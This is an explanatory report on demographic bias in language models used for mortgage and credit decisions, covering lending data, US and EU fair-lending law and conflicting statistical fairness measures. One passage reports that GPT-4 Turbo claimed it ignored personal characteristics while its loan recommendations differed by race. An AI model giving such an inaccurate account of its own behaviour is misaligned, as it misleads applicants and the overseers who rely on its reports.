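# Reducing Demographic Bias in Language Models Used for Credit and Financial Decisions

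## Language models in lending and financial advice

Banks, mortgage companies and advice services have begun to use language models, which are computer programs that produce text, in work that affects who gets credit and on what terms. Demographic bias in this setting means that a model's answers change with an applicant's race, sex, age or other protected characteristic (a trait whose use in credit decisions the law forbids or restricts) while the facts that bear on repayment stay the same. The prompt may state the characteristic outright, or it may contain only a proxy, which is information that reveals the characteristic, such as a name or a neighbourhood. Researchers look for this bias mainly with matched-application tests, which submit the same application twice and change only the characteristic or its proxy. Much of this research concerns American mortgages, because public records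 exist for millions of real applications.

### One mortgage application

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, describe the usual path of a mortgage application in the United States. A borrower contacts a lender or broker, and a loan officer quickly checks the borrower's credit score and stated income. Some borrowers give up at this point, and the rest file a formal application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer helps with the paperwork but does not make the decision.

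The application then goes through an automated underwriting system, software that estimates the risk that the borrower will default, or fail to repay as agreed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each have their own system, and Fannie Mae's is the most common. These systems are statistical models, not language models, and fair lending rules bar them from using race or neighbourhood. A human underwriter makes the final decision and does not have to follow the software's recommendation. For example, the underwriter may refuse an application that the software passed because the income could not be confirmed or the appraisal came in low, or approve one that it did not pass because the applicant has a good explanation for an old missed payment. Many lenders also add stricter rules of their own, called overlays.

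Mortgage lenders rely heavily on three numbers. The credit score summarises a person's record of borrowing and repaying, and a higher score means lower expected risk. The debt-to-income ratio divides all monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, by monthly income. The loan-to-value ratio divides the loan by the value of the property. A $400,000 loan on a $500,000 house has a ratio of 80%, and the remaining 20% protects the lender if it has to sell the house to recover its money.

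A higher interest rate raises a borrower's debt-to-income ratio by increasing the monthly payment. *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who earns $6,000 a month, already pays $500 a month on other debts and wants to borrow $400,000. At 3% interest, the mortgage costs $1,686 a month and the debt-to-income ratio is (1,686 + 500) / 6,000, or 36.4%. At 7%, the payment rises to $2,661 and the ratio to 52.7%, which makes the same borrower more likely to be denied. Lenders deny roughly 8 to 10% of applications across most of the range of ratios from 20% to 50%, but the denial rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points at 50%.

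Lenders express small interest rate differences in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Bhutta and colleagues estimate that one or two basis points add one or two dollars to the monthly payment on a $200,000 loan.

A lender that denies an application must report the reason. Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024) list eight standard reasons in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities*: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral (a problem with the property or its appraisal), insufficient cash, unverifiable information, an incomplete application, and refusal by the mortgage insurer. For a ninth option, "other", the lender writes a short explanation. Affordability has become a more common reason for denial as interest rates have risen. The community lending group NCRC (2026) found that lenders cited the debt-to-income ratio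 in 42% of home purchase denials in 2025, up from 35% in 2021.

Lenders report mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Congress passed the act in 1975 out of concern over redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. The data cover about 95% of US mortgage activity and give the applicant's race, sex and income, the loan amount, the census tract and the outcome. Since 2018 they have also included the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios and the underwriting software's recommendation. Credit scores are in the confidential version of the data but not the public one. Each record describes an application, not a person, so the same person may appear in one lender's refusals and another's approvals.

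### What a language model does

An automated underwriting system predicts default from a fixed list of risk factors, whereas a language model predicts text. The model starts with a prompt, which might contain instructions, an application and a question. It estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of web pages, books and other writing, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. In instruction tuning, they train it further on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. They then usually train it on preferences, which are judgements about which of several answers is best.

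None of these training stages need include data on whether borrowers repaid their loans. When a general-purpose model is asked to decide on an application, it produces "approve" or "deny" because its training made that word probable after that prompt. The answer can still be sensible, since the training data included a great deal of writing about credit. But nobody has fitted the model to the lender's actual goal, which is the main way it differs from the software lenders already use.

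### Uses in finance as of 2026

The best-documented use of language models in mortgage lending is reading documents. Underwriters have to check a borrower's declared income, debts and accounts against bank statements that follow no common format, which is slow. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, report that loan firms have begun giving staff chat assistants for this task. They built a test from questions that users had asked one such assistant in live service. Typical questions are which deposits count as large, or whether payroll deposits match the employers named on the form. The best of seven models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that falls both when a model misses correct items and when it adds wrong ones. When asked to list transactions, it included at least one wrong entry 37% of the time. Toles and colleagues conclude that people still need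 to check the output.

Figures on adoption are harder to interpret because most surveys ask about "AI", which includes older statistical tools as well as language models. *Mortgage lenders slow to deploy AI, despite being a priority* (McNamara, 2026) reported in July that more than 80% of lenders were evaluating AI tools but only 17% had them in live production. In September, *5 practices helping mortgage companies implement AI* (McNamara, 2026) described the typical mortgage company as well behind the average bank, insurer or financial technology firm. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure, with 38% of lenders adopting AI by 2024. The 17% and 38% figures probably measure different things, since a firm can adopt a tool without using it in live production.

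The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of the uses. The regulators are gathering newer figures, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards generative systems and partly autonomous agents.

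The evidence for other uses is thinner. Customer chat and automated investment advice matter here because, in both, the model often has access to the customer's name and location, as *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) points out. The UK government's plan lists personalised financial support among the expected benefits for consumers. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether models can assign denial reasons, but their test does not show that lenders use models this way. On underwriting itself, American Banker's *How AI is supporting bank mortgage growth plans* drew on a survey of over 150 mortgage professionals, more than half of whom picked credit scoring analysis and AI-backed underwriting as areas where new technology would have the most effect in 2026. Their answers are forecasts and do not measure current use.

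Most of the experiments on lending bias simulate a general-purpose model that decides loans alone, which differs from all of these uses. Bowen and colleagues write that they do not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for underwriting directly. They chose the task as a test bed because real loan applications are available and the law is strict. If a model treats applicants differently even there, similar problems could arise in chat or advice, where the rules are looser.

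The industry's own rules point towards supervised use. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued in April 2026 and effective 120 days later, requires lenders that sell it loans to keep written policies on AI, hold their vendors to the same standard, and disclose on request which systems they use and why. *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026) reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association also backs keeping a human in the loop. Human review limits the harm from a biased model but may not remove it. An underwriter who starts from a model's list of suspicious deposits is relying on the model's choices, which may be biased. Toles and colleagues found that models labelled deposits from senders with non-English names as foreign far more often than deposits from senders with English names.

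### How bias can enter

The earliest source of bias is the training text. A model's answers can reflect attitudes in that text, which does not represent everyone equally. Bowen and colleagues cite work by Atari and others, who gave models psychological tests and found that the answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. If the text tends to mention certain names or districts alongside poverty or missed payments, the model can draw on that association when one of those names or districts appears in an application, whatever else the application contains.

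The text used to train language models also includes the fair lending statutes, but a model can reproduce a rule accurately and still give answers that break it. Bowen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, and got the answer that it relied on objective criteria and took no account of personal characteristics. Its recommendations in their experiment nonetheless differed by race.

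Past lending data are another source of bias when a lender trains a model on its own old decisions or includes examples of them in the prompt. A model that learns to copy underwriters will also copy any unequal treatment in their decisions. Even if the underwriters treated applicants equally, the data can reflect earlier discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues note that a person who loses work through discrimination may fall behind on debts and end up with a lower credit score, which later lenders then treat simply as a measure of risk.

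Bias can also come from the people who rate answers during preference training. This training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters score highly, so a prejudice that many raters share or fail to notice can spread to answers on subjects they never rated. Developers also use this training to reduce bias by rewarding even-handed answers.

### Racial gaps in human lending

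A biased model might still be an improvement on biased people, so the record of human lenders matters. García and Garriga found that raw denial rates for home purchase loans in 2024 were 27.2% for Black applicants, 21.0% for Hispanic applicants, 12.1% for white applicants and 10.1% for Asian applicants. The rates depend on which loans are counted. For conventional loans alone, which exclude the government-backed programmes that many Black borrowers use, Agarwal and colleagues give 2023 rates of 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants.

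Researchers disagree about how much of this gap remains among applicants of similar risk, and the disagreement is largely about credit scores. García and Garriga used public data, which did not include credit scores. They compared applicants at the same lender, controlling for income, loan amount and loan type, and still found Black applicants 7.8 percentage points more likely to be turned down than white applicants. They do not present this as a measure of discrimination. They calculate that unobserved factors would need only about a third of the influence of the observed ones to explain the whole remaining gap, and they think it plausible that credit scores have that much influence.

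Bhutta and colleagues used confidential data, including credit scores, on nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Black applicants' average credit score was about 40 points below that of white applicants. The raw Black–white gap in denial rates was 9 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points after they controlled for the underwriting software's recommendation, and to 2 after they also controlled for credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and other details. A well-known study from the early 1990s by Munnell and others, with similarly rich data, had found an adjusted gap of about 8 points.

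They argue that even 2 points overstates unequal treatment. The software is not given applicants' race, yet it was 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants who looked identical in the data, which suggests that the two groups differed in something the data leave out, such as cash reserves. The unexplained denials were also concentrated at lenders that are strict with everyone, and were close to zero at the most lenient. This argument is good for the average gap but weaker for individual lenders, because at least ten of the hundred largest had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more for each minority group studied.

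One of García and Garriga's results is harder to explain by missing credit scores, because it covers only applicants whom the software had already approved after considering their credit records. Lenders still rejected 14.0% of the Black applicants and 5.3% of the white applicants in this group. A gap of 6.6 percentage points remained after adding controls and comparing applicants within the same lender. Lenders' own stricter credit score requirements, known as overlays, could still explain part of the difference, but the public data are not enough to determine how much.

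Some of the disagreement is about how to present the same result. *The role of race in mortgage application denials*, a Minneapolis Fed paper, puts the remaining Black–white gap in denial rates at 2.9 percentage points, close to Bhutta and colleagues' figure. Lenders denied only 3.0% of white applicants in the Minneapolis Fed sample, so the same gap means that a Black applicant was about twice as likely to be denied, which is how Horowitz and colleagues describe it.

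These estimates concern decisions on completed applications, but people can miss out on a loan before that stage. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, studied more than 37 million applications and found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to leave theirs incomplete. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign that lenders discouraged minority applicants from applying, but minority borrowers who got a loan received poorer service during the process. Firms now want to use chat assistants for tasks such as helping with forms and answering borrowers' questions, and approval rates alone would not reveal bias in those tasks.

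## What lending law forbids

Two federal statutes forbid discrimination in American lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages as well as buying and renting homes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers every aspect of a credit transaction (Black, Bogen et al., *The Fair Lending Model*, 2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules under ECOA, called Regulation B.

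Whether a gap in approval rates violates either statute depends on how the gap arose. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

Regulation B contained a test for disparate impact until 2026, when the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed it. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The practice was lawful if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by a less harmful means, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative.

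### Three cases

If a lender states an applicant's race in the prompt, and the model recommends denying a Black applicant it would have approved if the prompt had said the applicant was white, that is disparate treatment. The lender could be liable even if stating race never changed the recommendation, since the CFPB says that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically break the law.

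A model that is given an applicant's name but not their race is harder to classify under the law. A name is not a protected characteristic, and nearly every application includes one. But a name has no bearing on repayment, so if changing it changes the recommendation, the most likely explanation is that the model is responding to race or to something it associates with race. That fits the general definition of disparate treatment, with the name standing in for race.

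Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, using neutral criteria that act as proxies violates ECOA only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that passes whole applications to a model probably has no such intention. Its position would be weaker if it found in testing that the model marked people down for their names and kept using it, but the bureau left the courts to decide what evidence of intent is enough. Under disparate impact, intent would not matter, and the lender would struggle to identify a business need for marking people down this way.

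In the third case, the model's inputs exclude race and names but include a factor correlated with race, such as the credit score. Black mortgage applicants have lower scores on average than white applicants, so a minimum score will exclude a larger share of them. If the lender chose the minimum to predict default and applies it to everyone, it isn't engaging in disparate treatment. A disparate-impact claim could still succeed if the minimum were stricter than the risk justified, or if another measure predicted default about as well with a smaller gap between the two groups.

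More accurate models do not necessarily avoid this problem. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites a study of US mortgage data by Fuster and others, which found that replacing a traditional underwriting model with a machine-learning one increased disparities between racial and ethnic groups. This happened mainly because the newer model could find statistical relationships that the simpler one missed. The paper also cites Bartlett and others, who found that algorithmic lenders had smaller rate disparities against Latino and Black borrowers than traditional lenders did, but had not eliminated them.

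### What ECOA requires of a lender

ECOA originally covered only sex and marital status. Since 1976 it has also forbidden creditors to discriminate based on race, colour, religion, national origin or age, or because an applicant receives income from public assistance or has exercised rights under consumer credit law. The public assistance provision matters for models that read documents, because a bank statement can show benefit payments.

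No system may use race, sex or any other protected characteristic except age as a scoring variable. A credit scoring system may use age as a predictive factor if the system is statistically sound and does not count old age against an elderly applicant. Any other system is "judgmental" under Regulation B and may consider age only to determine a pertinent element of creditworthiness. A general-purpose language model would probably be judgmental, since nobody has fitted it to repayment data.

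Applicants also have a right to know why a lender refused them. The lender must notify them of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it denies the application, it must either give its reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Regulation B requires the lender to state the specific, principal reasons for its decision. It cannot simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

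A language model can write a fluent, specific reason for almost any denial, but that reason may not be the factor that led to it. A lender that copied such explanations into its notices could unknowingly give applicants false reasons. Testing which changes to an application alter the decision would provide better evidence of the actual reasons than the model's explanation.

The law also applies to conversations before and after the decision. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists servicing and collection among the activities that Regulation B covers, and the regulation separately forbids discouraging people from applying. The 2026 rule narrowed that ban to words or images that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a denial or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. A chat assistant that told a retired person not to bother applying would still create a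 problem for the lender. Shorter or less helpful answers to people with certain names would be harder to challenge as discouragement, although they might still be disparate treatment of those who had applied.

### Where disparate impact stands

The Supreme Court first accepted disparate-impact claims in a 1971 employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA named *Griggs* as a guide for applying the act. The Federal Reserve, which wrote ECOA's rules at the time, put the doctrine into Regulation B as the "effects test". In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it has never decided whether ECOA does.

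In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 set a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In November, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025) proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and notes that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading.

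Applicants can themselves sue lenders, and courts have the last word on what a statute means, so a lender cannot treat the 2026 rule as settling whether ECOA prohibits disparate impact. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does. The CFPB describes weaker precedent. By its count, two federal appeals courts accepted the doctrine without analysing the statute's text, and two others assumed it applied without deciding the question.

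The rule also faces court challenges. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes, as Rouzer reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this suit as the second such case.

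The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the 2015 decision. For car loans, credit cards and other non-housing credit, whether such claims are available now depends on state law and on how courts read ECOA.

State law can be stricter than federal law. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes a regulation that New Jersey adopted in December 2025 and that covers home lending. State officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. According to the lawsuit that the Mortgage Bankers Association filed in September 2026, the rule lets a challenger rely on census or national figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and it requires the lender to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The association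 asks the court to strike down the rule as unconstitutional and in conflict with federal law. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the case.

### The argument over disparate-impact liability

Opponents of disparate impact under ECOA argue first from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has found the doctrine in laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" the listed characteristics, which the CFPB reads as a ban on unequal treatment. The bureau gives little weight to the 1976 Senate report because Congress did not enact it as law.

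Second, they argue that the doctrine pushes lenders towards the conduct that ECOA forbids. A lender that may be liable for unequal outcomes has a reason to watch the racial results of each policy and adjust it until the results look acceptable. The bureau considers this a form of racial balancing that raises constitutional concerns. It adds that fear of liability can deter lenders from new methods, including AI models, that would expand credit. Some industry groups also told the bureau that lenders already have every incentive to lend to creditworthy people of any group.

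Supporters answer that "on the basis of" is broad enough to cover effects, because the Supreme Court used the same phrase when it described disparate impact in *Griggs*. They also point out that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that the provision could refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness and a deliberate plan.

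Whether ECOA's text allows disparate impact claims is a closer question than either side suggests. Supporters can cite a 2015 Supreme Court decision that applied disparate impact to a section of the Fair Housing Act on real estate transactions, even though that section has no wording about effects. But the section includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if it covered only intentional discrimination, and the CFPB argues that ECOA has no comparable exemption.

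Supporters of the doctrine argue, on practical grounds, that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when a lender uses an automated model. Consumer advocates also deny that the doctrine has done the damage critics describe. *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argues that the bureau could not give one concrete example of the harms it feared, and that analysing disparate effects had led lenders to make their practices fairer. Others told the bureau that the number of loans is not fixed, so approving more people from one group need not mean refusing people from another.

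This practical argument is particularly strong for language models, because a model can pick up a bias from its training text without anyone at the lender or the model's developer intending it. A rule that requires intent may then leave nobody liable. The critics' worry about racial balancing is also real, because some of the simplest ways to correct a biased model use race.

### Supervision of banks' AI

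Banks answer to regulators as well as courts. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair lending and found that regular examinations by regulators had been the main reason for lenders' compliance work. Examiners can inspect a bank's practices without waiting for a complaint, which is valuable when applicants cannot see how a model treated other people.

Current guidance gives examiners little that is specific to language models. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance on managing the risks of statistical models with *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the bulletin as excluding generative and agentic AI because they are new and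 changing rapidly.

The OCC addressed banks' use of AI on 4 November in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the current administration's term for AI of all kinds. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses it covers. Examiners are to look harder at uses that matter more. A bank may classify a use by its possible consequences, how much decision-making it hands to the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. So a simple model that refuses loans on its own could deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that sorts documents.

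The OCC's framework is guidance for examiners and places no new duties on banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that this leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group says the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to judge for themselves how AI affects fair lending. It also faults the OCC for omitting the principle that boards and senior managers are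 ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. In a separate report, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

Part of the first demand is already law, since ECOA requires lenders to give specific reasons whatever technology they use. Requiring independent audits would add to existing law, because without them an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has little chance of discovering it.

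### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system itself as well as the lending decision. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places the strictest requirements on those it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, but not detecting financial fraud or assessing companies for loans. According to the Act's preamble, credit assessment systems affect people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity, and can perpetuate past discrimination.

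A language model that assesses borrowers falls within the category, just as a conventional scorecard can, because the system's purpose matters more than its design. A model that only prepares documents for a human underwriter might qualify for an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if it profiles individuals. A model that analyses a person's spending may well do so.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its data for possible bias, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses such a system for credit scoring must assign competent staff to oversee it and assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. An applicant harmed by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

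The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders can confirm the date that binds them in the current consolidated text.

### Why the law limits corrections for bias

Setting a different cutoff for each race is disparate treatment under ECOA, even if the purpose is to reduce bias. Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender approves white applicants who score at least 70 and Black applicants who score at least 65. This brings the approval rates closer together, but a white applicant who scores 67 is refused and a Black applicant with the same score is approved, solely because of their race.

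ECOA allows lenders to set up special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise not get credit. These programmes could once select participants by race or sex, but the 2026 rule forbids for-profit lenders to select them by race, colour, national origin or sex. This removes the main way a commercial lender could openly consider those characteristics.

Corrections that treat every applicant alike at the moment of decision are legally safer. A lender can remove names from all applications, give the model the same instruction each time, or edit the model's internal processing the same way for everyone. It can also train the model on pairs of invented applications that differ only in race, then use the finished model without telling it anyone's race. An edit that raised scores only for applicants the model took to be Black would have the same legal problem as the separate cut-offs.

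The law is less settled on using race during development and testing. Lenders need to know or estimate applicants' race to test a model for racial bias. Several asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographics to check compliance, but the bureau declined to add this to the rule, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The bureau's constitutional argument could also apply to a lender that chose between two race-blind models based on which produced the smaller racial gap. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

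## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

A lender that wants to remove bias from a model first has to decide what should be equal. It can compare the model's answers to two versions of an application that differ only in the applicant's demographic group. It can also compare groups by their approval rates, by the model's mistakes, or by how often people with the same score repay. The same model can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by another, and in ordinary lending some of them cannot be satisfied at the same time.

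Suppose a thousand people in group A and a thousand in group B apply for the same loan. If everyone got it, 800 in A and 600 in B would repay, and the rest would default.

### Changing only the characteristic

A model is invariant to a protected characteristic if changing that characteristic, and nothing else, leaves its answer the same. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, treat the model as a function G whose inputs are the characteristic and everything else in the application, x. In simplified notation, invariance means:

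G(A, x) = G(B, x) for every application x

They ran each model so that the same prompt always produced the same answer, so any difference must come from the change. If a model's answers vary from run to run, a tester has to compare approval probabilities instead.

This test requires only the model and some applications, which can be invented, so it can be run without knowing who would repay. Cook and Kazinnik keep it separate from fairness, since a model could be unfair without reacting to group membership.

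### Approval rates

Demographic parity means equal approval rates across groups. If P(approve | A) is the share of group A's applicants whom the model approves, then parity means:

P(approve | A) = P(approve | B)

Analysts report departures from parity as the difference between two groups' approval rates or as their ratio. The ratio is usually P(approve | B) / P(approve | A), where A is the group with the higher approval rate. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from 1978 federal hiring guidelines, which Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) quote in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*.

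Calculating these measures requires lenders' decisions and each applicant's demographic group. HMDA data provide both for mortgages. Lenders are generally not allowed to collect applicants' race for other loans, so Coots, Bartlett and colleagues had to use estimates of race to study personal loans in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*.

A perfect predictor would approve exactly the 800 people in A and the 600 in B who would repay. Its approval rates would be 80% and 60%, and it would fail the four-fifths rule because their ratio, 0.75, is below 0.8.

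The ratio can also obscure a large gap when denials are rare. The 2023 denial rates for conventional mortgages given earlier, 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for white applicants, imply an approval ratio of 83.4 / 94.2, or 0.89. That passes the rule, even though Black applicants were denied nearly three times as often as white applicants.

### Error rates

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two measures that take repayment into account. Equal opportunity means equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

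P(approve | would repay, A) = P(approve | would repay, B)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would default:

P(approve | would default, A) = P(approve | would default, B)

A perfect predictor meets both conditions because, in every group, it approves everyone who would repay and no one who would default.

Now suppose the lender still knows who would repay but approves 700 people in each group to achieve parity. It turns away 100 good borrowers in A and lends to 100 people in B who default. Among the people who would repay, it approves 87.5% in A and 100% in B. Among those who would default, it approves none in A and 25% in B. Because these rates differ between the groups, the model fails equal opportunity and equalised odds.

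### Calibration

Many lenders use scores before they reach a yes or no. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score repay at the same rate whichever group they are in:

P(repay | score s, A) = P(repay | score s, B) for every score s

In the strict version, that shared rate also equals the score, so 90% of people with a score of 0.9 repay. Predictive parity, a similar condition for yes-or-no decisions, requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. Approving 700 people in each group violates it, because all 700 repay in A but only 600 (85.7%) repay in B.

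Real lenders cannot predict repayment perfectly. Suppose a model scores each applicant either 0.9 or 0.4, and 800 people in group A and 400 in group B score 0.9. In both groups, 90% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers would repay, so the score is calibrated. If the lender approves only the high scorers, it lends to 720 of the 800 applicants in A who would repay, but only 360 of the 600 in B.

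| Measure (A / B) | Perfect predictor | 700 approved per group | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% / 60% | 70% / 70% | 80% / 40% |
| Approval-rate ratio, B to A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 100% / 100% | 87.5% / 100% | 90% / 60% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 0% / 0% | 0% / 25% | 40% / 10% |
| Repaid, among those approved | 100% / 100% | 100% / 85.7% | 90% / 90% |

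### The missing outcomes of people who were denied

Calculating error rates requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender never learns about the people it turns down. The lender using the calibrated score would see that 360 of its 400 borrowers from group B repaid, but it would have no repayment records for the 240 good borrowers it refused. Since it approved everyone it knows to have repaid, a naive calculation would put its approval rate for good borrowers at 100% in both groups, when the true figures are 90% and 60%. Calibration has the same problem, since the lender can check it only for people who got loans. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes credit data as selectively labelled for this reason.

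Elzayn and colleagues found a partial workaround for the problem. They first matched HMDA records to loan-servicing data, because HMDA data do not cover what happens after a loan is made. They then looked for pairs of nearly identical applications that probably came from one person applying to two lenders, and estimated that over 92% of the pairs did. If one lender made the loan and the other refused it, the repayment record shows whether the refusal was a mistake. This method still leaves out people whom every lender refused, and errors probably matter most for them.

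The definition of default also affects the results. Hardt and colleagues used credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within about two years. At a score of 620, 18% of people defaulted by that definition, but the chance of default on a new loan was around 2%.

Some researchers work around missing outcomes by treating a past lender's decision as the correct answer. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023) warns that those decisions may themselves be biased. Equal opportunity measured this way shows only whether the model agrees with past approvals equally often in each group. A model that exactly reproduced a prejudiced loan officer's decisions would therefore get a perfect score.

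### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that predictive parity and equal error rates are incompatible when the groups' underlying rates differ. She was studying a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but the same algebra applies to loans. If p is the share of a group who would repay, and v is the share of its approved applicants who repay, then:

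approval rate among defaulters = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × approval rate among repayers

If v is the same in both groups but p differs, the two approval rates cannot both be equal across groups. The only exceptions are a model that approves nobody and one whose approved applicants all repay.

With the calibrated score, nine approved applicants repay for every one who defaults. Suppose the lender kept that ratio in B and raised its approval rate for good borrowers to 90%, to match A. It would approve 540 good borrowers and 60 defaulters. Those 60 would be 15% of the 400 people in B who would default, whereas the 80 approved defaulters in A are 40% of A's 200. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can therefore hold together in this example, but equalised odds cannot hold with them.

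Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

All three fairness conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups repay at equal rates. A model can nearly meet all three only if it is close to one of those two cases, so loosening the conditions slightly does not help much.

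The proof is short. Strict calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay. Let y be the average score of those people and x the average score of those who would default, with both averages the same in A and B. Then:

800y + 200x = 800 (group A)

600y + 400x = 600 (group B)

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the groups repaid at the same rate, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions, including giving everyone the same score.

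Demographic parity in scores, meaning equal average scores across groups, also conflicts with calibration when repayment rates differ. The result holds however the lender produces its scores, so neither a better algorithm nor a human underwriter can avoid it unless they predict perfectly.

### Which measure suits credit

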